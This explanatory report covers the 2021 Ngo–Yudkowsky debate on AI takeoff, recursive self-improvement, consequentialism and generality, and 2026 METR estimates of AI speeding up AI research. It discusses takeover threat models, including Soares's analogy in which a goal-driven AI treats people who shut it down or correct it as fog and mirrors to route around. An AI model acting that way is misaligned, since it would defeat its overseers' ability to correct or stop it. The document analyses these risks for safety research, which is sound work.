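# Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains: takeoff and generality

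## The 2021 conversation and the debate behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act across about as wide a range of problems as a human can, or wider. People who study its risks have long disagreed about how it would arrive. Some expect AI to become more useful fairly smoothly, so that slightly weaker systems with nearly as much impact come before the very powerful ones. Others expect its impact to jump once the technology crosses some threshold. The disagreement matters for alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, because the answer affects how much practice people get before a mistake becomes fatal. On 14 September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this and several related questions in a typed conversation that lasted a little over four hours, including breaks.

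### The participants and the format

Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he had helped found, and had been writing about the dangers of AI for about two decades. Ngo was newer to the field. He had been an engineer at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the podcast interview *13 - First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022) introduces him as a governance and forecasting researcher at OpenAI. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated. Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), did not take part in this session, but Ngo appealed to his arguments within the first few minutes. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists these affiliations for Yudkowsky and Christiano, and describes Ngo as "now at OpenAI".

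The talk took place on Discord, a chat service, in channels that MIRI had set up for the purpose. It continued a discussion that Ngo and Yudkowsky had held between 5 and 12 September about how hard alignment is, while Soares and Ngo kept running summaries in shared documents. Rob Bensinger posted the logs in *2021 MIRI Conversations* with light edits, mostly to typos, paragraph breaks and the order of some messages. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) described them as "relatively unedited and raw". The log of 14 September came out in mid-November. It includes comments that Yudkowsky added on 14 November, and MIRI (2021) posted the next log on the 22nd.

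So the text records what people thought as they typed, with a few second thoughts added. Yudkowsky also asked readers not to summarise him with phrases like "Eliezer's main idea is". He said that what he argues in a conversation depends on where the other person is stuck, and that a fair summary would report what he replied to whom. His request is reasonable, and his explanation implies that the time he spent on a topic is poor evidence of how important he considers it.

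### From Hanson to Christiano

The argument goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they both wrote for. They disagreed about what people now call takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky's case rested on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. If each round comes quicker than the last, one system could far surpass everything else. Yudkowsky calls this runaway process FOOM.

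Hanson expected AI takeoff to be more like the Industrial Revolution. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells it, he pictured many people improving many technologies over decades, with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and no single moment at which industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky's scenario took anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on what one counts as the start.

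They also differed over how far ability in one area carries over to another. As Yudkowsky recalled in 2021, Hanson thought AI would need training in lots of specific domains, with little transfer between them. Yudkowsky had answered that humans can design cars even though they have no car-design cortex in the way they have a visual cortex.

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, came next. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict text and could also translate, do some arithmetic and write simple code. These advances came from engineers finding better training methods and using far more computing power, not from systems redesigning themselves.

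Yudkowsky took GPT-3 as a defeat for Hanson. He told Ngo in their first conversation that reality had landed "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", since a fairly simple design had generalised more than even he had argued it should. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson on breadth, but he also counted it as some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that strong reasoning and the pursuit of real-world goals are closely tied. GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing anything. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 mostly combined a vast number of memorised shallow patterns, and so provided little evidence about minds that solve problems in a deeper way.

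Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looked less and less likely as machine learning advanced. Christiano then took up the case for gradual change, restating and extending it in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". This report calls his position the gradual view. It is also known as "slow" or "soft" takeoff, though "slow" is a little misleading because this view also predicts enormous change. Yudkowsky's position, the jump view, is also known as "fast" or "hard" takeoff. It holds that AI's impact can leap at some threshold even if the underlying technology improved in small steps. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

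### The terms of the argument

Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" here to mean searching through possible courses of events and choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, not the ethical theory of that name. For example, a driver who finds the road to the ferry closed estimates when each of the other routes would reach the harbour and takes the one that gets there in time. Yudkowsky's plainer phrase was "navigating a path through time". He insisted that a mind can do this without putting it into words or noticing it.

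Expected utility puts numbers on such choices. For each action *a*, multiply the value (utility) of every possible outcome *o* by its probability, and add up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose someone assigns a utility of −10 to getting soaked and −2 to carrying an umbrella all day. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−10) = −3, which is worse than −2, so this person should take it. With a 10 per cent chance, going without has an expected utility of −1, which is better than −2, so they can leave it at home.

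Hardly anyone does these sums, but the claim is that an ideally consistent agent acts as if it did. The usual argument for this claim relies on "money pumps". For example, someone might pay a penny to swap a plum for a pear, another to swap the pear for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a plum. They would then have the plum again and be three pennies poorer. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who wanted to understand what he meant by utility should find such pumps a few dozen times, as homework.

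Generality is the ability to handle kinds of problems that a mind was not trained or selected for. Ngo, talking to Filan, connected it with learning from few examples and with acting coherently over weeks or months. In all these cases, he said, memorised tricks are not enough and the system has to get "more out of less". Yudkowsky suspected that there is a core of generality, a compact mechanism that works across many domains once it is complete.

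A pivotal act is an action, made possible by a powerful AI, that lastingly prevents any other AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky thought somebody would need to carry one out because too many groups would soon be able to build an AGI and scale it to lethal strength. Even in the best case, he expected this to happen within three months to two years of the first AGI. His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the chips that AI runs on. He offered it to show how much power a pivotal act requires, and said he had a different and more manageable act in mind. Ngo proposed a gentler candidate, an AI that makes faster progress on alignment than people can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous work than nanotechnology.

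Soares used an analogy, which MIRI quotes in its guide to the series, to explain why consequentialism and safety are in tension. He compared a plan that can hit a narrow and distant target to a laser with machinery to refocus it in fog and redirect it around mirrors. In this analogy, people who shut the AI down are more fog, and people who try to correct its aims are more mirrors. The designer therefore wants a system that overcomes nearly every obstacle but gives way to these people.

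### The course of the day

Ngo opened by claiming that Yudkowsky, in his early writing on self-improvement, had trusted a powerful abstraction too much and given too little weight to how messy the world is. He suspected that Yudkowsky was doing the same with consequentialism. Yudkowsky admitted an error about what would come first, but denied that it counted against either idea. They moved on to "miracles", Yudkowsky's word for ways in which events might turn out better than his model predicted. Ngo asked whether the chance of one saving humanity was above or below 10 per cent. Yudkowsky said it was below, largely because people seemed so unprepared to make use of one.

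Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed utility at the end of the morning and for most of another hour after a break. Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky gave deliberately mundane answers: people want some things more than others, they think some events are likelier than others, and if one way of making money is blocked, they look for another. He compared these to the evolutionary psychologist's prediction that humans enjoy sex, which people dismiss as common sense even though the theory explains it and the world could have been otherwise. Ngo replied that thinkers cleverer than either of them had badly overrated theories that fitted existing data, and that deep theories usually produce surprising results, as probability theory did with the applications of the central limit theorem. Yudkowsky said that in that case every working algorithm built on expected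 utility should also count as a success for the theory, though he thought this was too easy a way to score points. Because natural selection and humans were the only known examples of general optimisers, he thought he had to reason from old data and lower his confidence accordingly.

Ngo's complaint seems right about the everyday examples. They fit equally well with people being bundles of habits and drives that are only roughly coherent, so they give little reason to think that a trained neural network will come close to the ideal. But Yudkowsky did make one testable forecast, that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes by value, weigh courses of events by likelihood, and divide limited resources roughly in proportion to the product of the two. Soares thought they were going in circles, and guessed that they disagreed about what one can conclude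 from a given observation. If so, the same facts could leave Yudkowsky fairly sure and Ngo undecided, and no further fact about AI would settle their disagreement.

After another short break, they discussed governments. Yudkowsky expected almost no useful preparation from them, and Ngo thought he was too quick to interpret events pessimistically. Ngo then asked about technology before AGI, and had Yudkowsky name the least impressive feat he believed no AI would manage before the world ended. Yudkowsky chose making two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells though not the molecules, using a nanosystem or biosystem the AI had designed itself. More generally, he named inventing a whole engineering discipline in a domain that can't be simulated in detail with modest computing power. He expected the first AI that could do this to be the kind that ends the world.

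Ngo asked Yudkowsky for his biggest disagreement with "Takeoff Speeds", and remarked near the end of the conversation that their dispute seemed to depend "to a surprising extent" on that subject. Yudkowsky started a running commentary on the essay the same afternoon. He and Christiano later debated it directly, and one of their main examples was the step from chimps to humans.

### The crux

Soares had identified the issue at midday by proposing two cruxes, points where a change of mind would change the larger conclusion. The first was whether "non-scary cognition will be able to end the acute risk period", meaning whether an AI that is not yet a dangerous consequentialist could perform a pivotal act. The second was whether to expect "a longish regime of pre-scary cognition", long enough for people to study such systems and learn how to align the dangerous ones.

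If the answer to either is yes, alignment becomes a much easier problem. If an AI could end the danger without being dangerous itself, nobody would need to solve the hard version. A long period of capable but manageable systems would let engineers make mistakes and correct them, as they do with most technologies, and Astral Codex Ten adds that governments would have time to notice. With neither, the theory has to be ready beforehand, and its first real test comes on a system that can kill everyone if the theory is wrong. Even a long period helps only if the lessons from weak systems still hold for strong ones, which is a separate question from how fast progress goes.

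Late in the session, Soares tried to state Yudkowsky's view, suggesting that Yudkowsky was pretty confident humanity would not pass slowly through a "half-capable" stage. Yudkowsky replied that his model allowed such a stage and that he would have no right to feel cheated if it came, but he didn't expect it. Ngo and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed about how likely the stage was, and it is hard for any single event to prove either of them wrong about that.

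Ngo's own views are harder to identify. He told Yudkowsky that he had mostly been trying to clarify Yudkowsky's models rather than make claims of his own, and that he would prefer to continue that way. In Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a set of notes on the series, a reader complains that this made it difficult to see where the questions were coming from. The idea that much of Ngo's hope lay in the half-capable stage comes from Soares, who called it a "shakier extrapolation". The transcript is therefore a cross-examination of Yudkowsky's position, and weaknesses in his answers are not in themselves a case for the alternative.

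Ngo later added to that case. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, dated 25 September, he argued that narrow AI would reach superhuman performance in many kinds of scientific research, and he was hopeful about rewarding AIs for doing well on bounded tasks. In March 2022 he told Filan that he expected "a noticeable and significant ramp up" to AGI. He was unsure whether the ramp-up would take more than a couple of years, and he found it plausible that it would be over before governments or the machine-learning field managed to change course.

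## Recursive self-improvement

Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had trusted one abstraction, optimisation applied to itself, too much in a messy world. This criticism was first of all about recursive self-improvement (RSI), Yudkowsky's main argument against Hanson in 2008. At the start of their written discussion, Ngo said Christiano had made a strong case that AI would progress substantially before RSI took over.

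Yudkowsky replied that AlphaZero and deep learning, not Christiano, had changed his mind about this. He had concentrated on an interesting way for AI to become more powerful and missed a boring one, which was to use far more computing power. In 2008, he said, "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something and actually getting progress" was not a well-known recipe (TPUs are Google's AI chips). He partly blamed his attention to the audience. Because many readers agreed with Hanson, he had worked on how Hanson might be right and how to persuade those readers, and had neglected the possibility that events would be more extreme than his own view.

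This concession was limited, since Yudkowsky said he had always presented RSI as a way for a sufficiently capable AGI to go much further, not as the way AI would reach human-level generality. He still believed that a sufficiently smart AGI would FOOM if people lost control of it. Deep learning had not tested that claim, because nobody had built such an AGI.

### The Law of Earlier Failure

Yudkowsky said his mistake was similar to one he calls the Law of Earlier Failure. Projects usually fail at one of many duller stages, before they reach the most interesting stage, where people like to imagine them failing. For example, a company may worry whether its app will cope with a million users, then collapse because it can't hire enough programmers to write it.

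Yudkowsky used this example to distinguish an argument that is wrong from one that is correct but turns out not to matter. If the company reached a million users and its servers crashed because the engineers had misjudged the load, the engineers were wrong about something that mattered. If the company never finds its programmers, the engineers' calculations about the load may be correct but make no difference. Yudkowsky thought his argument about recursive self-improvement was of the second kind.

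Ngo considered the difference mainly semantic. Anyone who forecasts from an argument, he said, also assumes that nothing else will break it or make it much less relevant. If that assumption is false, the forecast is wrong however good the argument was. Yudkowsky agreed, and said the lesson was to state such assumptions explicitly. Ngo seems right about how to score the forecast, but the distinction still affects what to learn from it. Someone who misunderstood RSI should revise their theory of it, while someone who overlooked scale should look for other factors they missed.

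Yudkowsky also said that messiness is of very little use to a forecaster unless it indicates which way events will differ from the theory. Ngo answered that it does indicate a direction, because the theory will tend to apply less well. Deep learning fits both remarks. Recursive self-improvement mattered less to the progress of those years than Yudkowsky had expected. But AI also advanced faster than Hanson had expected, so anyone who took messiness as a reason to expect slow progress would have been wrong.

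### From RSI to consequentialism

Ngo wanted to apply the lesson to Yudkowsky's current argument, that sufficiently powerful AI will be consequentialist and very dangerous for that reason. His inference had three steps:

1. This argument leads to extinction only if nothing else breaks the idea of consequentialism, or makes it much less relevant, first.
2. Another surprising revolution in AI would make that harder to believe, even if nobody can say what the revolution will be.
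3. Someone who knew in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming should have been less confident that RSI was important for understanding AGI and its risks.

By the same reasoning, someone who now expects another surprise should be less confident about consequentialism. Yudkowsky accepted that there might well be another surprise before AGI, but he objected to counting on a helpful one, which he compared to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball is a 37. He had already told people to prepare for unknown "miracles", and he asked why they should suspect consequentialism in particular. He also saw little connection between consequentialism and recursive self-improvement, and thought consequentialism was much simpler.

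The lottery comparison works only if helpful surprises are rare among possible surprises. Yudkowsky has reasons to think they are, since he believes that very few possible AIs would be safe, but Ngo was questioning some of those reasons. Anyone less sure of them has reason to give the inference a little weight. It deserves only a little because deep learning brought powerful AI sooner, in networks that their makers understood poorly, and that surprise was not reassuring.

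### Mediocre before great

In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano had argued that AI would go through a stage of being only mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. After *n* generations, a starting number N₀ becomes:

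N = N₀ × *k*ⁿ

After 10,000 generations, a *k* of 0.999 leaves about 0.00005 of the starting number of neutrons, while a *k* of 1.001 produces about 22,000 times the starting number. For AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, so a tiny change in design could separate an AI whose progress fizzles out from one whose progress runs away.

The arithmetic is right, but the speed depends on how long a generation lasts. 10,000 rounds of improvement take a week if each round takes a minute, and about 190 years if each takes a week. Below the threshold, one neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself, before the reaction dies out. The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Researchers whose AI was approaching the threshold would therefore have some warning, because they would see each of their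 own discoveries lead to increasing amounts of further progress, provided *k* rose slowly enough for them to notice.

Yudkowsky didn't expect a long gap between AI that is mediocre at improving itself and AI that is great at it. He pointed out that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time by evolutionary standards. By that comparison, mediocre self-improvement might arrive only a month or an hour before great self-improvement, and not necessarily five years before.

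Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this later that evening. Christiano saw AI as joining an effort humans were already making. If human researchers contribute progress *x* and AI contributes *y*, with *y* growing faster, total progress is *x* + *y*. AI then makes little difference while *y* is small, and doubles the pace when *y* equals *x*. In this model, AI overtakes humans when it is about as fast as they are. Christiano asked why AI would instead overtake them when it takes ten seconds to double in capability and humans take a year.

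After that, progress could speed up enormously. Christiano mentioned doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total is:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 / (1 − ½) = 24 months

The first three doublings take 21 months, and all the rest fit into the last three months. No real process could complete the series, because making chips and running experiments takes time. Still, a perfectly smooth process can leave only a year or two between the first obvious speed-up and something that looks like FOOM. Christiano's account adds an early period when AI is already useful for research and people still do much of the work.

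Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure "real actual AI progress", and asked whether a slow journal editor would count as holding up the whole process. Christiano said he meant the field's total output, with bottlenecks taken into account. Yudkowsky also said he would not be surprised if there were a powerful prototype that nobody had used to automate large parts of AI research, either because earlier versions weren't good enough or because big companies hadn't adopted them. AI doing all of the research sounded to him like something that happens after the end of the world. Christiano allowed one route to a hard takeoff. He thought a sudden jump was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then one day became willing.

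### What was left of the argument in 2022

Soares returned to RSI in a 2022 post. He wrote that its important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans far behind, and he thought this was still true. The important conclusion had never been that people would build a "seed AI", meaning a fairly simple AI that reaches great ability by rewriting itself. He and others had learned over the previous decade that people might fumble their way to an AGI that could do extraordinary things before it had improved itself much.

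Christiano, who wrote the main reply, said that even Hanson expected AI to improve itself, only less suddenly and not all in one place. Christiano saw improving AI as one more human activity, and expected AI to become superhuman at it at roughly the same time as at other tasks. He guessed that AI would surpass humans at between 15 and 60 per cent of tasks before it did so at AI research. He saw no special moment at which *k* passes 1, because research by humans already builds on itself. He recalled that Yudkowsky had once written that AI would become an exceptional programmer because humans lack a "codic cortex", a part of the brain specialised for code. He said that actual AI was instead learning to program with much the same tools and styles as people.

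He also expected that when AI was doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median guess of about a trillion. He thought people would still be able to measure the pace of research by how quickly AI improved on standard benchmarks.

Soares answered that his expectations didn't rest on RSI. He thought there were probably other thresholds, like the one that humans crossed and chimps didn't, and that RSI would add to the effect of crossing one. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had earlier confused the threshold for RSI with these others, and apologised. This concession goes further than Yudkowsky's in 2021. If Soares is right, someone who rejects the reactor example altogether would still have to address the jump view.

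### The speed-up at Anthropic

By 2026 researchers could measure some of this. The evaluation group METR studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks.

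Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR settled on a factor of roughly two for well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

For recursive self-improvement, the cause of the acceleration in AI R&D matters more than its rate. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. But METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR staff found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80 per cent figure largely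 on trust.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because agents were still poor. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and looked much the same, so it may just be the result of adopting the same training method later. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, offers some support for this. It found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and that separate trends for reasoning and other models fitted best, with the reasoning trend two to three times as steep.

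METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has continued, and the redacted evidence is relevant to that question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the result unsurprising but noted that others had expected much less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

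Even a doubling implies that AI is helping researchers a great deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly calculates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three. Cotra allows for software progress being two to three times as fast as before.

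Finding better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the work, progress rises with the square root of the work. Researchers would then need to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple the pace of progress. Because they would also use up the easy discoveries sooner, Cotra guesses that the required speedup is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

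The same model suggests why a runaway is harder than the series of 12, 6 and 3 months implies. In the example with equal contributions, going from twice the old pace to four times would require a software contribution of seven units, which means researchers working 49 times as fast as they did without AI. Better AI might make them that fast. Cotra thinks the gains could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

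Code output is another way to estimate how much AI helps researchers. Kwa starts with a strict bottleneck. If researchers spent half their time on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would let them finish only twice as many projects. A larger rise in useful code would mean that AI was speeding up the other work too. It is hard to know how much of the extra code is useful, though, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

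METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". This matters for the 2021 dispute because it is close to the stage Christiano described, in which humans and AI together make progress about twice as fast. It counts against the scenario of a prototype that nobody had used to automate research. But it is weak evidence of how long the stage will last, and Yudkowsky had accepted that such a stage was possible.

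A gradual speed-up is a useful warning only if someone measures it in time. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but they think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Google DeepMind and pretraining loss

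In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, since its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI could be a major factor without progress accelerating if its help was making up for discoveries getting harder to find.

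OpenAI's figures look the most dramatic. They measure pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

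The bend in the curve could come from AI improving AI, but gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of human research and unused computing power took effect within a few months. The curve would look the same in either case. Telling them apart would take a record of which ideas produced the gains and who had them, or several more years of data, since a backlog eventually runs out.

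Loss is also an incomplete guide to what AI can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The broad capability indexes don't show the sharp break that OpenAI's loss does. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

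Christiano had asked Yudkowsky whether plots of loss against model size would look distinctive as AI reached a core of generality. Yudkowsky said it would hardly contradict his view if the decisive technology made no big jump on existing tasks but improved much faster on tasks that few people were paying attention to yet. OpenAI's graph can't settle this because it plots loss against time, which combines the effects of larger models and better methods.

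## Chimps, humans and how generality arises

Yudkowsky suspected that there is a core of generality, largely because of human history. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. People later built nuclear reactors and flew to the Moon with much the same brains. Yudkowsky explained this by saying that a simple pattern can generalise very widely.

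### From the savanna to the Moon

Ngo and Yudkowsky reached this subject through consequentialism. Ngo pointed out that evolution had optimised the way people pursue goals for a different environment. He thought that way of pursuing goals could work in a new environment only if the two were strongly similar, or if people could reflect on how their own minds worked. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that although the brain is large, the structure that explains why it works is much smaller and so can carry over to situations only weakly similar to the old ones.

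Multiplication gives a rough idea of what he meant. Someone who memorises all 144 products up to 12 × 12 still can't work out 13 × 17. Learning the table up to 9 × 9 and the rule for carrying takes less memorising and lets them multiply numbers of any length. Yudkowsky thought pursuing goals was more like the carrying rule. His favourite evidence was the Apollo programme, in which "protein blobs" trained to run around the savanna also went to the Moon.

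Ngo still wanted predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky argued that humans wouldn't choose actions by their predicted results unless strong optimisation for outcomes tended to produce minds that do. He was right that old facts can support a theory. How strongly they support it depends on how likely they would be if the theory were false, not on when somebody noticed them. But people can unknowingly bend a theory to fit what they already know, and predicting in advance guards against that. This was Ngo's worry, and Yudkowsky's answer doesn't address it.

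Yudkowsky relied on old facts because he had only two data points, natural selection and humans. Ngo replied that this made the theory's lack of successful predictions about either one a more serious omission. Having little evidence is a good reason to use all of it, but doesn't make it any stronger. The two data points also aren't independent, since natural selection produced humans. The Moon landings show that at least one kind of mind can generalise enormously, but not which feature of that mind was responsible, or whether gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, tends to produce that feature.

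### The argument from chimps

In his commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", published with the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky turned the human example into an argument about AI. It has five steps:

1. Chimp and human brains differ little. Yudkowsky said that chimps have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech".
2. Their impact differs enormously. Chimps have less than 10 per cent of humans' effect on the environment, and they have no spaceships that get 10 per cent of the way to the Moon.
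3. Natural selection adds genes, and not too many of them at a time.
4. Humans nevertheless became capable in a great many domains at once, including metallurgy and nuclear physics, which none of their ancestors had faced. A small change to a design can therefore unlock many domains together.
5. The range of possible minds contains at least one step like this, so AI developers may come across one too.

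The 95 per cent is a figure of speech, because nobody has a scale for brain technology, but the first three steps of the argument are fairly safe without it. Yudkowsky was attacking the inference that an AI with 95 per cent of the final technology should have at least 10 per cent of the final impact. One clear counterexample is enough to show that this inference sometimes fails, but not how often.

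To make the idea concrete, Yudkowsky sketched what the step from chimps to humans might have been. Chimps already have perception, a library of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and humans might be what results from adding some reflection. An AI that got this far could then grow in ways a brain can't, since its makers could give it 100 times as many GPUs. He declined to give his real account of what AGI needs because he thought publishing a correct one would be dangerous. That may be a good reason to withhold it, but it leaves other people with only the chimp example to work from.

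### What evolution selected for

Christiano had already answered this argument. He wrote that chimps are nearly useless because evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, not because it selected for usefulness and failed until it got to humans. Whatever a process optimises tends to change continuously, while other qualities can change very fast. For example, someone who breeds dogs for small size will get slightly smaller dogs each generation, but the dogs may go from being unable to fit through a cat flap to fitting easily in a single litter. AI developers do select for usefulness, so if universality is very helpful, they will build it as early as they can, even in a slow and expensive form, and it will first appear in systems weaker than humans.

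Yudkowsky agreed that the curve of generality should look somewhat different when people are optimising for it, and he called it "very plausibly true" that universality would first arrive in a weak system. But he didn't think this meant progress would be smooth. Somebody could give the first such system 100 times as much computing power. It might also have shallow skills that primates lacked when they started to think deeply, such as writing code as well as Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was arguing from ignorance, by noting that circumstances differ and then returning to smoothness as the default.

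Christiano's essay does contain a more exact point, which is that the prior probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the chimps. Let J be the hypothesis that intelligence comes in jumps even when people optimise for usefulness, and let E be the gap between chimps and humans. Learning about E multiplies the odds on J by:

P(E | J) / P(E | not J)

The top of this fraction can't be more than 1. Suppose Christiano's explanation has probability *s* if J is false, and makes a gap like E almost certain. The bottom is then at least about *s*, so the fraction is at most about 1/*s*. Someone who gives J a one in three chance starts with odds of 1 to 2. If *s* is 0.5, the evidence from chimps can at most double these odds to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. If *s* is 0.1, it can raise them to at most 5 to 1, or about 83 per cent.

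Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often have low prior probabilities, which amounts to saying that *s* is small. That suspicion is fair in general but seems weak here, because everyone agrees that evolution wasn't selecting for science, and the only doubt is whether this is enough to explain the gap. If *s* is moderate, the chimp comparison is a reason to take jumps seriously but not to be confident that one will happen.

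### Culture as the missing step

Ngo had once found the argument from human evolution fairly compelling, but he changed his mind when he looked at the details. He and Yudkowsky debated his reasons in comments on the case he wrote in September 2021. Ngo listed three main differences between humans and chimps. Humans have bigger brains, three or four times as big as he recalled it. They have small adaptations that help them learn from each other, such as infants' attention to language and mimicry. And they grow up surrounded by culture.

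None of these is a new way of thinking. Ngo considered a major change in the underlying algorithm unlikely, because human and chimp brains are so similar and the two lineages split so recently. He thought chimps have reasonably general intelligence, but that it isn't aimed at learning the skills that make humans productive. This view challenges the fourth step of Yudkowsky's argument, since the small change would have made culture possible, and culture would have given humans access to the domains.

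Ngo thought culture had been so limited before humans because its growth depends heavily on how accurately people pass it on. A simple model shows why. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *f* of what the previous one knew and discovers an amount *c* of its own. The total then settles at:

K = *c* / (1 − *f*)

A society ends up with twice what one generation can discover if *f* is 0.5, ten times as much if *f* is 0.9, and a hundred times as much if *f* is 0.99. Slightly better copying can therefore transform a species even if no individual gets better at discovering things. Ngo argued that AI can't repeat this gain because developers train it on human language and culture from the beginning.

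Ngo drew some odd predictions from this. One was that chimps with the human adaptations for culture and cooperation, raised as humans are, could do manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. He found the results from chimps raised in human families, such as Washoe, moderately impressive but very uncertain. He also claimed that a species with a chimp's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimps are to physical survival, would be superhuman at science. Yudkowsky had trouble picturing such a species, and nobody can test the claim on animals.

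In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky did not deny that culture was important. He said that complicated systems often have thresholds, and that culture was one of humanity's. He thought AI would probably have strange thresholds of its own, and that its story looks simple only because nobody knows it yet. For example, it might be possible to enlarge AIs or join them together, which can't be done with brains. He compared this to "communication between humans, but squared". Ngo answered that it was hard to make a neural network use more computing power while it was running.

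That was true in 2021, but reasoning models have since made it much easier, and Yudkowsky was right about this detail. The steeper trend that Epoch AI found for reasoning models is a big change, but so far the effect has been far smaller than the difference between a chimp and an engineer.

In a comment on Ngo's document, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested another possible threshold, where small improvements in reliability could have very large effects on long chains of reasoning. An AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step task without error 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. For 1,000 steps, the same improvement raises its chance from about 0.004 per cent to 37 per cent. Someone who measured only the long tasks would see a jump, but could have predicted it by measuring shorter ones too.

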